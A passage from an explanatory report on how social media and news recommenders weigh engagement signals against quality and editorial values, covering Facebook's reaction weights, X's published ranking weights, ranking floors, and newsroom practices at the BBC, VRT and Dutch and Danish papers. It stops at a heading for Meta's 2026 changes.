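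The weights that allowed for noise produced the most value by the researchers' measure. They relied mainly on "love" and "wow", whereas the weights that ignored noise relied mainly on "love" and likes. Their top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-rated websites than the top links under either alternative. These last two findings are more persuasive because the ratings came from fact-checkers and outside experts. The measure of value came from the same reactions as the weights, and nobody asked users what they thought of the links. "Love" is also a doubtful standard for news, since people can be glad to have read about a factory closure but will rarely love the report. The researchers suggest that a platform could use survey answers as the standard instead.

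### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that got friends and family talking to each other over public posts that people consumed passively. It called the new aim "meaningful social interactions". The company presented the change as good for users even if they spent less time on the site, so it was an attempt to correct a flaw in engagement as a measure by changing the weights. But a comment thread counts as interaction even when people are insulting each other.

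Leaked documents show that when Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them five times the weight of a like, and this ratio reportedly stayed the same until 2018. Choosing a reaction takes slightly more effort than pressing "like", which may have made it seem a stronger sign of value. But "love" and "angry" got the same weight, and according to internal evidence that Milli, Pierson and Garg cite, weighting "angry" reactions so heavily made false, toxic and poor-quality posts more common.

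*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the Washington Post's analysis of the documents, reports that the average post scored a few hundred points, but some reached a billion or more. A penalty that cut such a score by 90% would still have left the post far above its competitors.

After the 2018 change, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the media company BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that it was helping divisive material go viral and so rewarding people for making more. Political parties in the European Union told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had "forced them to skew negative in their communications", which led them to more extreme policies. BuzzFeed and the parties depended on Facebook for their audience and had reason to complain about any change that cost them readers. The parties may also have found the algorithm a convenient excuse, although their account of their own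 conduct was unflattering. If they were right, the weights affected what parties offered to voters, including voters who had never used Facebook, and measuring only the feed's users would have missed that effect.

Facebook once counted an angry reaction as five likes, but later cut its weight. Meta now reduces a post's distribution when it predicts that a user will choose the angry reaction, report the post or hide it. This should discourage deliberate provocation, but it may also demote an accurate news story about corruption that makes readers justifiably angry.

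Meta's public description of the feed doesn't give any weights, so no one can use it to check them. Meta says that the feed uses more than 100 prediction models, and it sorts the main ones into three groups by how well they identify valuable posts. The top group still uses the language of 2018 and includes the chance that a user will "meaningfully interact" with a post by some combination of commenting, reacting, sharing and viewing. The middle group includes the chance of a comment alone and the chance that the user will find a news article informative. Meta adds that the importance of each prediction varies with the person and the post. A like is very informative for someone who uses the button freely, while time spent reading may be more informative for someone who never presses it. If the importance of each prediction does vary in this way, Facebook has no single list of weights that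 it could publish.

### The weights that X has published

X has disclosed more about its ranking than any other large platform, though not steadily. The company, then called Twitter, first released part of its ranking code in March 2023. Messing, in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, described the release as heavily redacted and incomplete, but it did include weights. PostEverywhere, which sells a post-scheduling tool, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the author then engages with. A report had a weight of about −369, according to helloai in *X just open-sourced its algorithm again*. The figures soon changed, and the Knight First Amendment Institute noted in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* that the company had already updated the file containing them once since the release.

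In January 2026 X published the code of a new system. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* quoted its owner, Elon Musk, calling the algorithm "dumb" and promising an update every four weeks. X's description in May gave the formula and the predicted actions but not the numbers, which came out on 13 August. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest list of them. Mick, an X user who read each release with help from the AI model Claude, follows the changes up to early December in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

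| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send the post in a private message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

In August, X's ranking score gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply or quote 5, and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take that action, regardless of how many people already have. Social Media Today had presented the weights as points earned per action, and many readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5). X added the correct explanation to the code the next day. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they would barely affect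 the score without a very large weight. Even with that weight, the report term for an average post subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

The August weights change the result in the earlier school budget example. The newspaper's story, with a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, scores 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. The angry post has a 6% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.03 + 0.20 − 0.234 = −0.004 and ranks below the story. But a 0.1% chance of a report is high by X's account. If a report were a thousandth as likely as a like, the angry post would score about 0.216 and rank well above the story. The order changes at a report probability of about 0.07%, so the ranking depends on how accurately the model can predict such a rare event. Someone who knows the weights would also need the predictions to tell which post Maria will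 see.

Replies have lost much of their advantage over likes. In 2023 a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and in August 2026 it counted ten times as much. Original posts by someone whom the user follows and who follows the user back are an exception. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walkthrough of the August code, found that X adds 15 to the reply weight for these posts, raising it from 5 to 20. This seems to be the change behind Nikita Bier's statement on X, reported by 404 Media, that predicted replies now got 15 times more weight on friends' posts. By the published numbers, the weight is four times as large.

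A single weight is easy to misread because its effect depends on the other weights. Mick reports that X raised the penalty for "not interested" in four steps between August and December, from 43.2 to 55.72. X also raised the weight of a like, so one predicted "not interested" now offsets about 79 predicted likes, down from about 86 in August. Mick's conclusion that the button now lowers a post's score more is true relative to reports or private messages, whose weights didn't change, but not relative to likes.

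In November, X also began to deal with gaming directly by labelling posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to its code, a post labelled as reply bait gets no credit for predicted replies, but Mick couldn't confirm that the rule is in force because the final setting that turns it on isn't in the public code. The rule makes sense in terms of strategy-robustness because X can lower the reply weight to zero only where a producer has manipulated the behaviour, while real conversations keep their full value. This depends on how accurately the software detects reply bait.

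Viewing time is harder to assess. Musk announced in October that X was developing better predictions of it, and IBTimes UK called the effect on users' feeds uncertain. The August code gave each predicted second a weight of 0.004. The model may rescale its predictions before using them, but if it doesn't, 30 seconds of reading would add 0.12 to a post's score, as much as a 24% chance of a like. By December, Mick had found a weight of 0.385 for opening a post and staying at least ten seconds. The formula also included a prediction of whether the user would finish a long video, but its weight was zero.

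X then adjusts the sum, and these adjustments can matter as much as the weights. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts by accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%, and so do replies and reposts by accounts the user follows. A final step reorders the top posts for variety. Its setting ranges from 0 (only variety counts) to 1 (only the score counts), and X had set it at 0.65.

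None of the main predictions described in these accounts of the code is about how a user would answer a survey. "Not interested" comes closest to a stated preference, and it can only lower a post's score. X has therefore published a detailed record of how it weighs one behaviour against another, but that record shows little about how it would weigh behaviour against a user's considered opinion.

### Prices and floors

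The weights determine how much a high prediction on one measurement can offset a low prediction on another. With weights of 15 for comments and 1.05 for the survey, one percentage point on the predicted survey answer adds as much to the score as 0.07 percentage points on the predicted chance of a comment. A high enough chance of a comment can therefore always offset a prediction that people will consider the post a waste of time.

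The alternative is a minimum requirement, or floor:

maximise engagement, subject to quality ≥ a chosen minimum

If the company sets a floor of 0.4 for the predicted survey answer, post A is excluded because its prediction is 0.3, and this would be true even if its chance of a comment were ten times higher. A floor prevents engagement from making up for quality below the minimum, but quality above the minimum doesn't improve a post's rank, so the most engaging of the remaining posts ranks first.

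The trade-off curve, which is the Pareto frontier from Cunningham's appendix, makes the difference easier to see. Suppose that in some invented units the most engagement available at each level of quality is

engagement = 100 − c × quality²

where c measures how much engagement quality costs. Each further unit of quality costs more than the last, because the platform gives up the least popular junk first. With a weight of 6 on quality, the ranking moves along the curve until one more unit of quality would cost 6 units of engagement. With c = 1 this happens at a quality of 3 and an engagement of 91. A floor of 3 picks the same point, so on the day of the decision the two methods look identical.

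They differ when conditions change. A scandal might make gossip more tempting and double the engagement lost by favoring quality, or better publishers might arrive and halve that loss.

| Cost of quality | Weight of 6 | Floor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| As expected (c = 1) | Quality 3, engagement 91 | Quality 3, engagement 91 |
| Doubled (c = 2) | Quality 1.5, engagement 95.5 | Quality 3, engagement 82 |
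| Halved (c = 0.5) | Quality 6, engagement 82 | Quality 3, engagement 95.5 |

With the weight, the company always gives up 6 units of engagement for the last unit of quality and the quality level varies, while the floor holds quality at 3 and lets the engagement loss vary. In the second row, the floor makes the company give up 12 units of engagement for the last unit of quality, twice what it had agreed to. In the third row, that unit takes only 3 units of engagement, so the company stops at the floor when it would have given up more engagement for higher quality. A floor suits a company that knows what it won't accept, and a weight suits one that knows how much engagement an improvement is worth.

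Some feeds also can't rank first under any weight. Suppose three feeds have engagement and quality scores of 10 and 0, 4 and 4, and 0 and 10. Whatever the weight on quality, at least one of the extreme feeds outscores the middle one. The middle feed does win if the platform maximizes engagement among feeds with a quality score of at least 3. Showing each extreme feed to half of the users could give a higher average on both measures, but half of the users would get a feed with a quality score of zero.

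A floor of 0.4 on single posts removes a post predicted at 0.39 and leaves one at 0.41 unaffected, even though survey predictions are far too rough to tell the two apart. The demotion in Meta's test of Retentive Relevance avoided this abrupt cutoff by starting near zero at the threshold and growing as predictions fell further below it. A floor on the average of a whole feed is also less sensitive to individual errors, but it allows a few very bad posts if the rest are good.

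The choice also depends on the period over which the company measures. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) prefer to include fairness, meaning a wider range of views for users and less concentration of attention on popular creators, as a term in the objective. Enforcing it as a hard constraint on every recommendation could greatly reduce engagement in the short run. Over a longer period, they argue, fairness may make up for lost engagement by keeping creators and satisfied users on the platform. YouTube's experience with "trashy" videos fits this, since demoting them reduced watch time for three weeks and increased it later. A team that drew its trade-off curve from the first three weeks would have wrongly concluded that improving quality reduces watch time over the longer run.

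When a value is one more term in the sum, enough engagement can outweigh it. This is acceptable for variety, since an occasional dull feed does little harm. It is harder to defend for a teenager's exposure to videos about extreme thinness, where each person's feed should have to meet a minimum standard.

X's code uses both methods. It trades variety off against other goals, with a setting of 0.65. But if a post's predicted negative reactions outweigh the positive ones, X squeezes its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive sum. The angry post about the school budget, at −0.004, would land there. Separate rules remove some posts altogether. These are stricter for strangers, because following an author switches off 26 of the checks. A spam filter that hides a legitimate post by mistake does less damage if the post came from a stranger than if the user asked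 to receive it. For Brazil's 2026 elections, X added a filter that removes certain posts from recommendations, with the relevant statute quoted in the code. A weight could not have guaranteed their removal, because a sufficiently popular post would still have got through.

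## Building editorial judgement into an automated system

A ranking formula can use an editor's opinion only after someone has turned that opinion into a number or a rule. Suppose a local newspaper has its own app, and its editor thinks everyone in town should see the report on the school budget. A model trained on clicks has no information about what the town needs to know. The editor can act at six points in the system.

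| Where | What the editor can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of items | Choose which stories the system may recommend | Has no effect on who sees which story |
| Labels | Mark the budget report as local and important | Depends on busy journalists labelling consistently |
| Business rules | Stop recommending the report once the council has voted | Rules multiply and can conflict |
| Reserved slots | Put the report at the top of everyone's screen | There are few slots |
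| Re-ranking | Give the report extra points for its value to the public | Somebody has to choose the points and their weight |
| Review before release | Check what the system shows next to the report | Reviewers see only a sample |

The experimental news service POPROX relies on the first of these. It sends subscribers a personalised daily newsletter containing only Associated Press stories, so professional editors have already approved every story. Its builders would like to include more editorial judgement. Many news apps put a shared "Top News" section above a personal "For You" section, but *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* reports that the builders found little research on how to combine the two. Their news feed also included the top ten stories for subjects such as sport, but no such list for the day as a whole.

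Labels can come from journalists or the public. Journalists at Swedish Radio mark whether their own stories serve the broadcaster's public service goals. According to *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (2025), the Dutch public broadcaster NPO polls thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched and uses their answers as a weight in its recommender.

*Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025) describes how editors at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT choose "hero" programmes for the most prominent place on the page of its video service, VRT MAX. The service relies mainly on algorithms to recommend programmes aimed at particular groups. It doesn't promote long-running soaps and other established favourites, because viewers know where to find them. Its manager told the researchers, "I will never hand over VRT MAX 100% to the algorithms",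 explaining that an algorithm can't always identify the stories the broadcaster wants society to hear.

Journalists whose work appears on other companies' platforms have none of these powers. For *It's just a robot that looks at numbers*, Alaqabawy, Satwani and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine journalists in Colorado and Texas, who described rewriting headlines and sending extra notifications in the hope that an algorithm they couldn't see would promote their stories. One wished readers knew that in a list of top stories, "top does not mean most important".

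Alaqabawy and colleagues propose re-ranking recommendations by a vote among software agents, each representing a journalistic aim, such as a variety of topics. For each reader, the system would select agents whose aims it had recently neglected and whose stories the reader might welcome. Those agents and the ordinary recommender would each rank the stories, and a voting rule would combine the rankings. The researchers haven't tested this with readers, and they acknowledge that journalists compete for attention. If journalists could vote for their own stories, the results would soon reflect their ambition more than the importance of the stories.

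### How the BBC reviews a recommender

The law gives public broadcasters aims that private platforms don't have. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain...and recommend* (2022) lists universality, independence, excellence, diversity, accountability and innovation. The BBC also makes or commissions everything it recommends, so each item has met its editorial standards before the recommender handles it. The risk is in how the system combines items, since it may put a distressing story in the wrong place or show so much of one kind of programme that others disappear.

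The BBC's recommendations team has published an account of how it deals with this. Data scientists build the models and explain their trade-offs, while product managers decide what the product should achieve and how to measure success. Editors know the BBC's legal and editorial obligations and judge the recommendations against them. The three roles work together through five stages:

1. *Exploration.* Everyone meets to agree on the problem. Data scientists compare algorithms on stored data, looking mainly at accuracy and at how much of the catalogue each one covers. From here on, editors and data scientists keep a log of editorial decisions and how the software carries them out.
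2. *Model selection.* The team chooses an algorithm together with staff from the service that will use it. They might have to decide, for example, whether better accuracy justifies recommending a smaller part of the catalogue.
3. *Stress-test list.* Editors study the available content and list items that are likely to cause trouble, including political, legal and distressing material.
4. *Scoring sessions.* Data scientists run a prototype on the sample. Editors score its recommendations in an internal web tool and add comments, and the data scientists adjust the model or write new rules. They repeat this until the scores reach a threshold.
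5. *Monitoring.* Editors and product managers watch the system's output before the public can see it. The BBC releases the recommender only if quality stays above the threshold for a set number of weeks in a row.

The log matters because rules stay in the system after the people who asked for them have left. Suppose an editor notices a comedy about a funeral underneath an obituary, and a data scientist writes a rule to prevent it. A year later, a new engineer finds that comedies never appear under obituaries and suspects a bug. The engineer could find the reason in the log, and automated tests would show whether a later change had broken the rule.

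*Incorporation of Journalistic Approaches Into Algorithm Design* (Bastian, Trilling and Makhortykh, 2026) argues that designers should build journalistic values into an algorithm from the start, because adding them to a finished tool is too late. The BBC's process does this well. In *Building editorial values into scalable algorithmic recommendation systems*, a talk on the same kind of evaluation at the BBC, Alvarez calls recommendations "fundamentally, editorial choices".

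However, the team still judged its live recommenders by click-through rate (the proportion of displayed recommendations that people click), an approach it called naive. The editors' threshold therefore worked like the floors in the previous section, with clicks deciding between the versions that passed. The team also said it had not measured whether mixing the three roles improved the recommendations.

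Iordache and colleagues interviewed BBC managers in 2024 and found that growth still came before variety. The chief product officer said the algorithm should first find out what people like, and broaden their viewing only after the BBC had "earned our place" with them. The director of iPlayer, the BBC's video service, worried that viewers would think it was "trying too hard to push certain things to people". Managers defended putting growth first partly on public service grounds, arguing that the BBC can't serve everyone if people don't use it. The argument has some force, but it also makes variety easy to postpone indefinitely, because a service can always grow more.

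UnHerd (2026) reports that in August 2026 the BBC's director general, Matt Brittin, proposed a public service algorithm in the style of YouTube's, on an open platform for creative work and local news. A month later he said that the BBC must be an "antidote to the algorithm" (Pennington, 2026). An open platform would make the editors' task much harder, because they could no longer assume that every item had met BBC standards before it reached the recommender. They would have to judge individual videos as well as how the system combined them.

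### Rules, and the case they missed

Business rules are the most common way for newsrooms to control a recommender. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times*. Twelve of them described business rules as a crucial part of their work. Weather stories, for instance, expire after a fixed time. One organisation never shows an "if you liked" row based on a political programme, because it doesn't want to promote a political persuasion.

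The rules can be inconsistent or give outdated results. The interviewee who described the political rule said different teams had written similar rules differently, so nobody could call one version right. Another interviewee noted that a "most read" list usually counts the past 24 hours, so at four in the afternoon the top story may be yesterday's.

One interviewee described a failure that no simple rule would have caught. After arson attacks at a synagogue in New York, a system that matched articles by content immediately linked the news to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. Both articles concerned violence against Jewish people, so their content would score as similar. But the link implied that any news about Jewish people belongs with the Holocaust, and editors told the engineers that it might be inappropriate.

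The problem was the pairing, since each article was suitable on its own. If the newsroom had blocked the Holocaust Memorial Day article or lowered its score, readers would have missed it in places where it belonged. A thousand articles form almost half a million possible pairs, and a rule can block a pair only if somebody has thought of it first. The BBC team wanted to replace some of its blocklists with models that would make an item less likely to appear in an unsuitable context without affecting it elsewhere. The BBC already does something similar by hand on iPlayer. Its editorial lead for recommenders says that programmes about suicide or eating disorders appear there only when they are very relevant.

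The organisation in the synagogue case also uses visual tools to show recommendations to editors, which the interviewee found very helpful for spotting bad pairings. Three of the nine organisations have dashboards for the newsroom. One participant had used a dashboard to persuade colleagues that the system represented their values. Another used one to explain why an article that editors had expected to do well had failed to attract young readers. This second use may change the editors more than it changes the algorithm, by leading them to judge stories by clicks.

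Some newsrooms doubt that they should personalise news at all. One organisation removed personalisation after six months, partly because of echo chambers and partly because personalisation conflicted with its ethos. Everyone now sees the same news and can filter it by category.

### Blending relevance and editorial value

A rule either applies or doesn't, whereas a score lets editors express how much a story matters. Suppose the newspaper's model gives each article a relevance score from 0 to 1 and editors give it a second score for its value to the public. If w is the weight on editorial value, then:

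blended score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × editorial value

Article A, about a celebrity, has a relevance of 0.9 and an editorial value of 0.2. Article B, the budget report, has scores of 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on editorial value | Article A | Article B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.66 | A |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.69 | Tie |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.75 | B |

B overtakes A once editorial value carries more than 30% of the weight. This threshold depends on how far apart editors set their scores. If a cautious editor gave A 0.4 and B 0.6, the weight would have to exceed 60% for B to overtake A.

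*Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch financial newspaper, tried a blend of this kind on its website. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) describes how the newspaper's journalists, developers and data scientists first looked for editorial values that were both important and practical to build in. They chose surprise and freshness, and tested freshness because it was easier to compute and less risky for readers.

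They called it "dynamism" and measured it by how much a list changes from one update to the next. If two of the five articles in a new list were not in the old one, dynamism is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. To raise it, they gave recent articles a higher score:

recency score = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + log(1 + h))

Here h is the number of hours from the start of the test to the article's publication. The final score was half recency and half the model's confidence that the reader would click.

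From 25 November to 4 December 2019, 1,108 long-standing readers who had agreed to take part saw either the normal ranking or the blended one, chosen at random. Dynamism rose from 0.946 to 0.980, and variety within the lists and the measure of surprise rose slightly. The researchers measured accuracy with NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the articles a reader clicked were nearer the top of the list.

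| Part of the site | Normal ranking | Blended ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Articles missed last week | 0.547 | 0.534 |
| Top-five box on the front page | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| Full page of recommendations | 0.498 | 0.474 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and Lu and colleagues concluded that the newspaper could add an editorial value without losing accuracy. The result is encouraging, but a drop of almost 5% on the full page could still be real, because a short test can easily miss an effect of that size.

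The published formula also makes the test less demanding than it sounds. It counts hours from the start of the test, so the advantage of a new article soon fades. With natural logarithms, an article published 24 hours into the test scores 0.76, and one published after the first hour scores 0.41. Nine days into the test, a new article scores 0.843 and one from the day before scores 0.840. After halving, the newer article's advantage has shrunk from about 0.18 points to less than 0.002. If the newspaper used the formula as printed, the two rankings must have become very similar by the end. Adding freshness is also an easier case than the budget report would be, since people who read financial news usually want the latest anyway.

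### Steering the mix of subjects

An editor may care more about the overall mix of recommendations than about single articles. She might accept that sports fans see a lot of sport, but object if sport makes up 40% of all recommendations. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu et al., 2026) offers a simple way to change the mix without retraining the model.

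The newspaper first estimates what share of its recommendations each category gets across all readers, and then sets a target share. If each article belongs to one category, the method adjusts the predicted chance that a reader will click on it:

adjusted score = (target share ÷ current share) × predicted chance of a click

The method multiplies each story's score, which is the reader's predicted chance of clicking on it, by the topic's target share of recommendations divided by its current share. It then rescales each reader's scores so that they add up to 1. Suppose sport has 40% of the recommendations, politics has 10%, and editors want 20% for each. The method halves every sport score and doubles every politics score. If Maria has a 3% chance of clicking on a match report and a 2% chance of clicking on the budget story, her scores before rescaling become 1.5% and 4%, so the budget story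 moves ahead. A keen sports fan's scores of 12% and 1% become 6% and 2%, so the match report stays first. The overall mix moves towards the target, and readers with strong preferences keep much of what they like.

The name comes from statistics, where "label shift" means a change in how common each category is. A known correction adjusts a classifier's predictions to match that change. Here the correction is "internal" because it works on categories of articles rather than the individual articles that the model ranks. Another setting mixes the corrected ranking with the original, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). Even the full correction is approximate, because the method assumes a change in who uses the service, and no such change happens.

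Kruse and colleagues tested the method on data from the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, which cover more than a million readers and 125,000 articles. They used two targets. The "editorial" target was the mix of categories in the lists editors had put together of articles available to readers. The other gave every category an equal share. In two tests, they compared the results with those of CaliRec, an older method that builds each reader's list one article at a time to match a target.

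The first test measured how far the mix in each reader's top ten was from the target, with 0 for a perfect match. For the editorial target, the new method reduced the distance from 3.80 to only 3.42 at best, while CaliRec reduced it to 0.50. The new method tries to correct the overall mix across all readers, which it did effectively, and doesn't try to give a sports fan the same mix as everyone else, so its weak result on this test matters less. It also raised the share of available articles that reached at least one reader's top ten from 88% to 92%, whereas CaliRec lowered it to 85%.

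A stronger correction can do worse than a weaker one. With the equal target, the distance fell from 4.87 to 3.16 at a strength of 0.3, then rose above 4 again near full strength. Rare categories such as opinion get very large multipliers under this target, so they probably began to fill the top ten.

The second test replayed more than 13 million stored page views and checked how often articles that readers had clicked ranked above those they hadn't. Accuracy rose with the editorial target and generally fell with the equal one. Adding an editorial goal can therefore leave accuracy intact, but the editorial target probably did well because readers had made the stored clicks on pages that editors had filled, which favoured rankings closer to the editors' mix. The target also came from counting the available articles, and no editor had said that it was the mix she wanted. A live test with a target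 chosen by editors would give a better estimate of any loss from adding an editorial goal, and Kruse and colleagues list live deployment as future work.

### Diversity and theories of democracy

Choosing a target mix is harder than reaching it. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of diversity. *Descriptive* diversity is difference between items, while *normative* diversity is variety that serves a purpose in society, such as letting readers hear several sides of a political dispute. A list with a football match, a recipe and a royal wedding has plenty of descriptive diversity but no normative diversity.

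*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) derives five measures of normative diversity from theories of what the media should do in a democracy.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Calibration | The subjects and difficulty of the recommended articles with those the reader has read before |
| Fragmentation | One reader's recommendations with another's |
| Activation | The emotional tone of the recommended articles with that of all available articles |
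| Representation | The political parties or opinions in the recommendations with those in all available articles |
| Alternative voices | The presence of people from minority groups in the recommendations with their presence in all available articles |

Theories of democracy differ on which results are good. On a liberal view, citizens should be free to follow their own interests, so a newspaper could show the budget report only to readers who care about schools. On a participatory view, everyone needs the same basic information to take part in public life, so all readers should get the report. A deliberative theorist wants citizens to weigh arguments calmly, and would put the council's case next to the teachers' objections. A critical theorist wants the media to challenge those in power, and might lead with angry parents whose children would lose support. High fragmentation suits the liberal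 view, while low fragmentation suits the participatory and deliberative views. Strong emotion is a fault on the deliberative view but can be a merit on the critical one.

For this reason, the scores have no pass mark. In a later framework called RADio, each score ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that neither end is inherently good or bad. Unlike the original measures, RADio can also give more weight to the top of the list, because an opposing view in twentieth place adds little if most readers stop after five articles.

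Researchers have begun to use the measures routinely. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) describes a research toolkit that calculates all five alongside ordinary measures of variety. In tests on Danish news, *D-RDW* (2025) measures activation from the sentiment of articles and representation from the political parties in them. These substitutes are rough, because an article may mention a party only to attack it, and software that scores sentiment may rate a calm report about a war as highly negative. Definitions also vary, so the same score could mean different things at two newspapers. *Democratizing News Recommenders*, for example, measures alternative voices by comparing how the recommended articles present an issue with how articles in the reader's history did, rather than by the presence of minorities.

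Public broadcasters often have a duty to offer diverse content, but according to *Diversity of What?* (2024), few have managed to build diversity as a social value into a recommender. VRT has come closest under a contract with the Flemish government that requires a recommender that broadens people's tastes. To meet this requirement, it gives each viewer a "taste score" based on six categories of programme. Someone who watches only drama scores 0, and someone who divides her viewing evenly among all six scores 100.

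Between September and December 2022, the score doubled among viewers who had started with a low one. The media regulator counted this as a clear result, though it also attributed some of the rise to programmes that editors had promoted by hand. Viewers with unusually low scores at one moment, perhaps because they are halfway through a drama series, tend to score higher later, so part of the rise may have happened without the system or the editors.

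The taste score is also purely descriptive. One VRT director complained that the algorithm gives a football match and a programme about how sport builds communities the same value, and wanted the second to count for more. That would require an editor to set an editorial score like the one in the blend.

### Edited and automatic playlists

Editors and algorithms can also divide the work, so that each does the part it does better. At Spotify, for example, staff choose the songs for the RapCaviar playlist, while an algorithm chooses the songs in Discover Weekly for each listener, based on what they and people with similar tastes have played. Spotify also combines the two methods in what it calls "algotorial" playlists. Editors choose a pool of songs to fit a theme, and an algorithm selects and orders songs from the pool for each listener. VRT also calls its own system "algotorial".

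In an invented example, an editor picks 200 songs for a running playlist and the system shows each listener 50 of them. The editor checks that every song suits a run, which a model might get wrong if people also play fast songs at parties. The algorithm then leaves out heavy metal for listeners who hate it. One editor can serve millions of listeners this way, which eases the conflict between care and scale that troubled engineers at the music data company The Echo Nest.

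The BBC does the same with video. Editors decide the order of the rows on the iPlayer homepage, much of which uses no algorithm. Only a few rows, such as "Recommended for you", are fully automatic. For "New and Trending", editors choose the programmes and an algorithm orders them based on what each viewer has watched.

In the mixed kind, the algorithm can undercut the editor's choices. An editor may include an unfamiliar song because she thinks listeners should hear it. If the algorithm orders the pool by predicted listening, that song will tend to fall outside the 50 that most people get, so hardly anyone will hear it even though it is in the pool. A service can check for this by counting how many listeners receive each song, and can set aside a few places for the editor's own choices.

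### Bias, and too much to review

Editors can overlook the same stories as their colleagues, and data from the Dutch newspaper provide some evidence of what they miss. Before the test of dynamism, Lu and colleagues compared the five articles that editors highlighted on the front page with the top five recommendations for each of 115 readers. The editors' lists drew on a narrower range of sections but a wider range of authors, and covered 30% of the articles the newspaper published each day. Any one reader's recommendations covered only 12%, but all readers' recommendations together covered 77%. The recommender could therefore show an article about an obscure industry to the few readers interested in it without putting it on everyone's front page.

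A recommender without editors would still be biased, because a model trained on clicks learns readers' habits and the effects of the page layout. The Dutch recommender offered a narrower range of authors because it had learned to favour those each reader already followed. Bastian and colleagues add that a ranking by popularity is easy to manipulate with artificial clicks and rests on the false assumption that the most popular stories are the most important to society. Editors' choices are easier to challenge if a newsroom records them, as the BBC does in its log, and measures their effects.

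A newsroom can also involve more people in judging stories. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* proposes asking a nationally representative sample to rate the public value of some news stories, then training a model to predict ratings for the others. This would reduce dependence on a single newsroom's outlook. But a national average can also be biased, since a story that is vital to a small minority might get a low rating from everyone else.

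The second objection is that editors can't review everything. The BBC publishes thousands of items a day, and VRT MAX had about ten people choosing content around the clock when its manager asked for twice as many. Random checks can still miss many bad recommendations. If editors check 300 recommendations and find nothing wrong, up to about 1% of all recommendations could still be bad, by a standard statistical rule. That could mean 10,000 bad recommendations a day on a service that makes a million.

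This is a good reason to use a stress-test list like the BBC's. Editors spend their time on articles about politics, court cases and violence, where mistakes do the most damage, instead of checking which recipes are recommended together. Labels also save time, because a journalist labels a story once and the label influences every later recommendation of it. Some of the organisations that Kareem and colleagues studied now use language models to produce these labels. Errors would influence recommendations just as widely, so editors would need to check a sample of the labels.

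Even so, some mistakes will get through. One of Kareem and colleagues' interviewees doubted that any method could capture everything that might go wrong. So a newsroom also needs a quick way for editors and readers to report a bad pairing after release, and somebody on duty with the authority to remove it.

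## Giving users control over the ranking

Readers disagree about what belongs at the top of a feed at least as much as editors do. A company can leave some of these choices to users by letting them change their own rankings. One user could ask for more local news and fewer angry posts, and another could ask for the opposite, without either having to persuade the other or the company.

A control works only if Maria knows it exists and can use it to express what she wants. The system has to interpret her request correctly and keep following it even when she later clicks on something she said she didn't want. The conflict also has to be between Maria's own clicks and her own intentions. A setting that hides politics may help her spend her evenings as she intended, but it won't satisfy an editor who thinks everyone in town should see the report on the school budget.

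### From a button to a different feed

The table lists the main kinds of control, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Control | What the user decides | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" button | Her opinion of one post | Which posts count as similar, and how much her opinion matters |
| Topic list | Which subjects she wants more or less of | What belongs to a subject, and how far to raise or lower it |
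| Request in plain language | Anything she can put into words | How to interpret the words, and how long to follow them |
| Sliders | The weight on each quality | Which qualities get a slider, and how posts score on them |
| Choice of algorithms | Whose ranking to use | Which outside algorithms to admit |
| Chronological feed | Which accounts to follow | Very little about the order |

Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in October 2022 and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Meta uses each press as training data. Meta (2022) said that likes and other interactions supply billions of examples, but its engineers had to model people's preferences from far fewer button presses.

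A choice of algorithms gives users much more power. The social network Bluesky lets people subscribe to rankings written by outsiders, and tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let them write their own. Most people won't want to write a ranking formula, but they can use one from somebody whose judgement they trust.

### What Meta introduced in 2026

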